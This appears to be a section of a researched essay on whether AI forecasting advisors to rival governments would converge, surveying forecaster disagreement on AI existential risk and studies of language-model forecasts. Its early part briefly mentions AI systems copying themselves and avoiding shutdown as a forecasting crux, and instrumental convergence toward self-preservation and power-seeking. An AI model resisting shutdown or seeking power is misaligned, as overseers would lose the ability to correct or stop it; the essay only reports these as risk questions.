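The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 22 people, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed strongly. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls.

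| Median in each camp | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

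The concerned camp moved by five points and the skeptics hardly at all. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused their changes. Yet the camps nearly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, and they were fairly close on whether it would eventually do severe harm. They disagreed mostly about how fast things would happen once such systems existed, and about whether an AI would develop goals that led to human extinction and be able to carry them out.

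The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But the Institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. If each such crux closed 5 percent of the remaining gap, it would take 14 of them to halve the disagreement. More would probably be needed, because the answers are likely to be related.

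The skeptics would have changed their forecasts most after demonstrations of AI systems seeking power or the development of new lethal technologies. The concerned camp cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A discovery that changed one camp's forecasts might therefore not change the other's.

Many people disagree because they haven't heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and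 Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 attendees at a Harvard event rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, none raised theirs and 20 percent lowered them. The attendees chose to come, and Soares works for an institute that campaigns on the danger, so this is weak evidence about what the public would think, but it fits the idea that arguments mainly persuade people who are new to them.

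In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, each camp could summarize the other's arguments well.

### Whether the groups moved as evidence came in

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, before most people had used a capable chatbot. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts' AI forecasts were better, but the overall scores gave neither group a strong reason to defer to the other about 2100.

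Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, published in November 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar answers, and where they differed the experts expected faster progress. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people nine months later. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

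On some questions, superforecasters have even become bolder than the experts. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent.

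This is weaker evidence than it looks that shared information makes forecasters converge. The panel's experts are a broader group than the concerned camp of 2023, whose members the organizers chose for being worried, so the panel doesn't show that the two camps have moved closer. Medians also don't show the disagreement within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If each expert's uncertainty about a date had a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central estimates were spread just as widely, the estimates of two experts picked at random would typically be about 14 years apart. When two governments each rely on one advisor, the distance between individual forecasts matters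 more to them than the distance between medians.

The groups can also agree and both be wrong. In spring 2026 the Institute asked them to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

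### Where sharing does work

Sharing information has a much better record on questions that are resolved soon. Starting in 2011, the Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The project recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics, mostly on questions that resolved within a year. The organizers named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters and put them into teams of 12.

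Good Judgment reports that superforecasters were 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the rival research groups, and that the median forecast of five elite teams did as well as elaborate algorithms that combined the forecasts of 1,200 people. These are the usual figures for the teams' success, and the Longterm Wiki repeats them. They are Good Judgment's own claims, but IARPA did drop the other groups and continue with Good Judgment alone.

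Combining forecasts helps for a simple reason. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters put D's chances in a battle at 0.6 and 0.8, and D wins. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, and the same is true whatever the forecasts are and whoever wins:

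squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

A group's average can therefore be accurate even if its members still disagree, and for a given level of individual accuracy, more disagreement makes the average more accurate. Good Judgment's results show that pooling improves forecasts, but not that team members came to believe the same thing. Rival governments would gain from pooling only if both adopted the combined forecast. They would also have to contribute honest numbers, which they have less reason to do than teammates working for the same score.

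### The officials whom advisors would replace

Most governments get their forecasts from officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. To see how well such people judge probabilities, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four institutions for advanced military education, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, over 90 percent took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, political and economic affairs was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates.

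When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they gave it 10 percent, it was true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit, and 96 percent of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. For comparison, when forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave an event a 95 percent chance, it happened about 85 percent of the time.

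Friedman also asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 questions split this way, the average answers to the two versions summed to 110 percent instead of 100, so wording alone produced an optimism gap of 0.10. If D's staff asks whether D would win and S's staff asks whether S would win, the same gap could arise without any secrets or patriotic feeling. That is enough to rule out a deal when the combined cost of war is only 0.08.

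Correcting overconfidence also brings rival forecasts closer. Suppose officials in D and S each give their own side a 90 percent chance, for an optimism gap of 0.8. If each government had an advisor that knew its officials' forecasting record and lowered their estimate to 57 percent, the gap would fall to 0.14, even if the two sides shared no information.

The survey measured quick judgments, and officials put more work into real decisions. Studies of actual intelligence forecasts have given mixed results. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 Canadian forecasts that found underconfidence, and one of 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation that found overconfidence at first and then improvement. Overconfidence also seems easy to reduce. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence had a better average score (0.274) than the others (0.291). An advisor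 that has seen thousands of its own forecasts succeed or fail should do much better.

### What a superintelligence would share with human forecasters

Good calibration doesn't guarantee agreement. In the nine-state example, both advisors' forecasts were correct on average and still differed. Whether superintelligent advisors would converge more than the tournament's participants therefore depends on why the participants failed to converge. The participants might have lacked time, taken pride in their opinions or updated badly, and a superintelligence might have none of these problems. Or they might have held different models of the world on a question where events rarely show who is right, and superintelligent advisors would face that difficulty too.

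The adversarial collaboration is evidence that a lack of time or understanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and could state the other side's case, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Pride is harder to rule out, because one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could reflect loyalty, but a sensible forecaster would also treat a change of mind by well-informed colleagues as evidence.

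The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned camp from the extinctions that often followed when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived on a continent. The concerned camp also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future. One reader of the report suggested that this difference came from the subject itself, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. In either case, the two camps could not settle which precedent to use by being more honest or spending more time.

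On the whole, the data suggest that participants disagreed mainly because they had different world models, and that ordinary human bias made the disagreement worse. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If haste or stubbornness were the main cause, their near-term forecasts should have been extreme too. Karger and colleagues could reply that bias is stronger when forecasters get no feedback, as on distant questions. The tournament can't settle this because it had no unbiased participants to compare with the others.

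Better reasoners might still disagree less, even without more feedback. People in each camp mostly committed to one way of seeing the problem. Suppose instead that one advisor gives the concerned camp's model a probability of 0.6 and the skeptics' model 0.4, while the other does the reverse. With the camps' final medians of 20 and 0.12 percent, the advisors' forecasts of catastrophe would be about 12 and 8 percent, a gap of about 4 percentage points compared with about 20 for the two camps.

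A war forecast resembles both kinds of question. Unlike human extinction, wars have happened many times, so advisors can start from past cases, and a war that begins next month may be over within a year. Advisors could also practice on many smaller questions of the kind that Good Judgment's teams answered well, such as whether a town will fall by June or how many shells a factory will make. Forecasts of near wars fought with familiar weapons are most like those questions, although experts can get these wrong too, as the American expectation that Kyiv would fall within days shows. A war ten years away between great powers, fought with weapons that nobody has used, is closer to the questions on which the tournament's participants failed to converge. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback and few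 good proxies for the outcome. If the two governments kept the peace, their advisors would get no feedback on their forecasts of a war between them.

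## How far AI forecasters agree with one another

Nobody can test a superintelligent advisor yet, but researchers can ask today's large language models, AI systems that learn mainly from text, to forecast events. Researchers can control what a model reads far better than what a person knows, so they can give two models the same articles, ask both the same question and measure the gap between their answers. This gap matters more to rival governments than accuracy does, because they can still have room for a deal if their advisors make the same mistake.

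### How accurate the forecasts are

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the best model on its ongoing test, ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Epoch AI explains that some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Others come from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. The models answer before the events happen, so they can't have learned the outcomes in training.

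The Forecasting Research Institute had expected AI to catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI probably already had, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

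ForecastBench also gives entrants the current price on its market questions, so a forecaster can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 entrants by 11 August 2026. On the market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so.

Professional forecasters still outperform bots in *FutureEval*, a program on the forecasting website Metaculus. The bots are automated forecasters entered by outside developers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that the bots trailed by 11 points on the site's scale in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. It also casts doubt on claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already public.

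Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested four models on questions from two prediction markets in September 2026, after all four had been released. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, and the market price scored 0.176.

### Correlated errors and wide gaps

Forecasters with similar scores can still disagree about particular events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read a question with some background and gave a single probability. Their Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, while the Metaculus crowd's was 0.084.

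Spiro mainly measured error correlation. A model's error on a question is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two models' errors rose and fell in exact proportion, their correlation would be 1. The average across the three pairs was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models worked like a single oracle with some noise.

The same figures imply that the models often gave very different probabilities. Both errors contain the same outcome, o, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

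(p_1 − o) − (p_2 − o) = p_1 − p_2

The average squared difference between the two forecasts is therefore

σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2 + (b_1 − b_2)²

where b is a model's average error, σ is the standard deviation of its errors, and r is the correlation between them. The Brier score equals σ² + b², which gives σ. For GPT-4o and Claude, σ comes to 0.411 and 0.395, b is 0.118 and 0.071, and r is 0.822, so the average squared difference is about 0.060. Its square root is about 0.25. By this arithmetic, the two models typically differed by 25 points, and Gemini differed from each of them by about 29. (These are root-mean-square figures, which give extra weight to large differences.)

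The models' training texts may have included the answers to some questions. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were within five points of the correct answer. Without those, the average error correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. But the typical differences between models were larger, because on the flagged questions the models were also within five points of one another. On the other 414 questions, the typical difference was about 29 points for GPT-4o and Claude and 34 for each of the other two pairs.

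A high error correlation on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that two forecasters think alike. Suppose two people ignore the questions and draw their forecasts at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are measured against the same outcomes, yet the forecasts typically differ by 28 points. Spiro contrasts the models with human crowds, whose members' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions.

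If D relied on GPT-4o and S on Gemini, and the two models differed by 29 points on D's chances, the optimism gap would be 0.29 if GPT-4o gave D the higher chance and −0.29 if Gemini did. If neither model's forecasts were biased toward the side it advised, each result would occur about half the time.

One bias Spiro found could consistently increase the gap. All three models gave "yes" answers too much probability, by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. They may simply have expected too many events to happen. But if the wording caused part of this bias, as with the NATO officials, asking one model whether D would win and another whether S would win would inflate both estimates.

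The models' mistakes also resembled human ones. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd was too confident in "yes" on roughly the same subjects as the models, most of all on technology. Spiro compared only five subjects, so this is suggestive, but it fits the idea that models learn errors from what people write. Advisors that had learned from the same military histories might share the mistakes in them.

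Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked how agreement changes when models can't have seen the answers. They gave four Claude models and two Chinese Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. Averaged across all pairs of models, the correlation between squared errors was 0.42 on events before the end of 2024 and 0.62 on events after the middle of 2025. Because these correlations use squared errors, they aren't on the same scale as Spiro's.

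| Pairs of models | Older events | Newer events |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| The two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The dates mark the Claude models' training cutoff, the date of the latest texts they were trained on. Both periods fall after the Qwen models' cutoff, which may be why the correlation between those two models rose so little. Li and colleagues think the models shared a cautious strategy for events missing from their training texts, keeping their forecasts close to how often such events usually happen.

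If so, advisors might agree more about an unprecedented war than about a familiar one, because neither would have enough information to depart from the average. But these correlations don't measure how close the forecasts were. A forecaster that always gave 20 percent and another that always gave 40 percent would have perfectly correlated squared errors, even though their forecasts were always 20 points apart.

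### What the models read

Models that search the web for themselves may disagree because they find different pages. To separate this cause from differences between the models themselves, Tao and colleagues recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 questions, every two days, while the questions were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to each model. In their main comparison, all four models received results from the same service.

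The scores show how far apart the models were, because averaging a group's forecasts lowers the Brier score by the variance of those forecasts. Just before the events, the four models' Brier scores averaged 0.225, and their average forecast scored 0.219. The variance was therefore about 0.006, which implies that two models typically differed by roughly 12 percentage points. The published scores are rounded, so the true difference could be a point or so higher or lower.

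Some of that disagreement came from models interpreting the same page differently. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the chance between 43 and 60 percent, compared with 6 percent on the market. In another case, one model mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming match, while the other three read them correctly.

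The search results affected accuracy at least as much as the model did. When Gemini 3.8 Flash made all the forecasts, its Brier score was 0.212 with the best search service and 0.255 with the worst. That gap of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models. One weak service accounted for most of the gap between services. The other three scored about the same, even though four in five of the pages that the services found appeared in only one service's results.

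Tao and colleagues also asked why the models sometimes did much worse than the market. They gave Gemini the outcomes and had it look for the fact that would have improved each poor forecast. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public facts the forecaster never saw as to facts it misread. Another search service had often returned the missing page. An AI judge's explanations are weak evidence by themselves, but they suggest that rival governments could easily narrow some disagreements by having their advisors exchange lists of public sources. This would reveal fewer secrets than exchanging forecasts, though a list would still show what interested a government and could include planted stories.

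Even a single model's forecasts can vary with how it remembers the same results. When Gemini kept notes from one day to the next, its forecasts differed on average by about 4 points from those it made with no memory, and by about 6 points from those it made by searching its old results for keywords. Notes could also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September, all four models kept recording signs of falling inflation and lowered their estimates of the chance of a rise, while the market's estimate went up.

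The four models disagreed less in the last days before an event than a week or more earlier, but the accuracy of their average forecast barely changed. So if the advisors' forecasts converged as a crisis deepened, a government couldn't take this as a sign that they were becoming more reliable. The earliest comparisons are noisier because few questions were open for two weeks.

In tests on past events, search results can leak the outcome. Tao and colleagues repeated the recorded searches for 60 settled questions and told each service to return only earlier pages, but one service's results still came close to revealing the outcome for 92 percent of the questions. With those results, Gemini's Brier score was 0.080, far better than the market's. Such leaks make models look more accurate, and probably more unanimous, since they all receive the same answer.

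### Five models and the war with Iran

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five AI models on a war that began after their training had ended, when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. Each model answered each question once, giving a probability after reading the same news from before that moment, up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments). Three of the models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) and two were Chinese (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5).

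Two models' probabilities for the same question differed by about 14 percentage points on average, and the root-mean-square difference was about 20 points. In about a quarter of the comparisons, they were more than 16 points apart. These differences are calculated from the published scores, each of which is 1 minus the distance between a model's probability and the outcome. The outcome was the same for all five models, so the difference between two models' scores on a question equals the difference between their probabilities.

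None of the 42 questions asked who would win a war. If they had, and two governments had picked their models at random, half of those wide differences would have made both sides more optimistic about winning, and half would have made both less optimistic. With a combined cost of war of 0.16, about one pairing in eight would then have left no deal that both sides preferred to war.

The models agreed about some of the most serious questions. All five put the chance that nuclear weapons would be used at between 3 and 15 percent, and the chance that Iran would retaliate at 80 percent or more. They disagreed most about politics. Their forecasts differed by an average of about 18 points on questions about Iran's new leadership and its signals to other countries, compared with about 11 on questions about energy supplies and prices. They were also less accurate on the political questions than on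 the energy ones. Advisors would probably find it easier to agree about fuel and shipping than about a rival cabinet's intentions.

On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models disagreed about American resolve. The United States had sent a very large force to the region, and mediators were reporting progress in talks with Iran. Claude interpreted the deployment as a commitment that Washington could no longer abandon without losing credibility, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini interpreted it mainly as leverage for the talks. Their scores imply that Claude gave a 36 percent chance that the United States would favor sanctions or diplomacy over force, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4 and 65 percent for Gemini. The models had the same articles, and each interpretation was reasonable. S faces the same ambiguity when it sees D mobilize and has to decide whether D is bluffing.

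The forecasters could also give similar probabilities while disagreeing about what had already happened. When asked whether Iran would retaliate, all five gave answers between 80 and 95 percent. Claude wrote that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases, while the other four wrote as if the American strikes might not happen.

Claude's answer also named Iran's new supreme leader, who was appointed three days later, according to the study's timeline. News sites often update articles without changing the date, so the collection may include some later facts. Li and colleagues deliberately left the articles unedited to imitate the confusion of real news.

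As the war went on, the models' accounts of it changed in similar ways. At first they expected talks or a short campaign to end the war, mostly within weeks. By 6 March they expected weapons shortages and economic damage to force an informal ceasefire, with a lasting settlement months or years away. Most expected the heaviest fighting to end in four to eight weeks. However, their probabilities on specific questions did not converge. The average difference between two models was about 10 points on the three questions from 27 February and about 21 points on the four from 6 March, though the later questions may have been harder.

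The models' country of origin had no clear effect on how closely their forecasts agreed. An American and a Chinese model differed by about 13 points on average, two American models by 16, and the two Chinese models by 11. In the prediction-market study by Li and colleagues, Claude and Qwen models had less similar errors than two Claude models did, but the Qwen models were also older and much less accurate, so the gap could reflect either origin or ability. China did not fight in the Iran war, though it bought Iran's oil and sold it weapons, so a dispute over Taiwan would better test whether national training changes a model's forecasts. Letting each model read its own country's press would also improve the test, since all five read the same mostly Western and Middle Eastern outlets.

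| Study | Models | What they read | Typical difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Three older models | The question and some background | 25 to 29 points |
| Li and colleagues, on Iran | Five models from early 2026 | The same news articles | about 20 points |
| Tao and colleagues | Four models from mid-2026 | The same search results | about 12 points |

Forecasts differ less among newer models with shared evidence, as the optimistic view of AI advisors would predict. But the three studies used different questions, and many of those in the last row were about sport, so the trend could come from the change in subject matter. Even a 12-point difference is too large for a deal when the combined cost of war is 0.08 and the difference makes both sides optimistic.

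### When a model sees another forecast

All these studies questioned the models separately, so they measure disagreement before any discussion. Tao and colleagues also ran a version in which Gemini could see the market price while it forecast and traded. Gemini kept about half of its original disagreement with the market. Where it had clearly differed from the price, it almost always moved closer but stayed on the same side. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still worse than that of the price alone.

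If two advisors treated each other's forecasts this way, each moving halfway toward the other's first number, they would agree on the midpoint after one exchange. But Gemini had more reason to trust the market price than an advisor would have to trust a rival's announcement. An advisor that always compromised would reward exaggeration, as would a rule that averaged the two sides' stated probabilities.

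Exchanging reasons could do more than exchanging numbers, because one model might point to a page that the other had missed. Tao and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which agents with different evidence made better forecasts by deliberating. But forecasts can improve without moving closer together. Konigsberg notes in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that language models in debates argue, revise their answers and sometimes fail to converge.

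### Whether a sampled number is a forecast

Konigsberg thinks Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models, because they have no beliefs. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and picks one partly at random. When it writes that rain has a 70 percent chance, this may mean only that "70" was a likely continuation of the text. The model may give a different number on another run, or a contradictory answer when someone rephrases the question.

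On this view, a disagreement between two language models given the same prompt has little value as evidence, because neither model has information the other lacks. Their answers differ because training produced different programs, or because of chance. Aumann's agents, by contrast, learn from a disagreement that the other agent has seen something they haven't. Konigsberg calls the models' disagreement "pseudo-disagreement" and concludes that neither model should change its answer because of it.

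Li and colleagues ran each Iran question once, so part of the 14-point average difference may be chance variation that would also appear between two runs of one model. Advisors could remove that part by answering each question many times and averaging the results. If each answer varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single answers would typically differ by 7 points even if the models' underlying averages were the same. Two averages of 100 answers each would typically differ by 0.7 points. Repetition would not remove any difference between the underlying averages, such as one caused by a model's tendency to treat deployments as commitments.

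The argument is weaker for rival advisors than for two copies of one model with the same prompt. Each advisor would have read its own government's secret files, so a difference between their forecasts could be evidence of what those files contain. A listener can also learn something about the world from a well-calibrated model's forecast, whatever process produced it. Collina and colleagues' method for reaching agreement requires only that the forecasts be calibrated, not that the models have beliefs.

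The test results also suggest that the models' forecasts depend on evidence. Without search results, none of Tao and colleagues' models beat a constant forecast of 50 percent. With search results, every model improved, and GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score fell from 0.260 to 0.217. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price, though it was much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

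Some forecasting systems keep an explicit estimate and revise it as evidence arrives, and Konigsberg says they may need separate treatment. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes one that updates a written belief step by step. On 400 past questions from ForecastBench, its adjusted score was 71.0, against 70.9 for the median superforecaster (higher is better). The answers were already known when the system was tested, so later information may have helped it.

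The optimism-gap test uses the numbers that governments act on, so it applies whether or not such a system believes its estimate, and even if chance produced the numbers. But what the governments should do about conflicting numbers depends on where they came from. If the advisors had different secret information, each government has reason to revise its estimate. If the numbers differ by chance, the governments could avoid a war by asking their advisors again.
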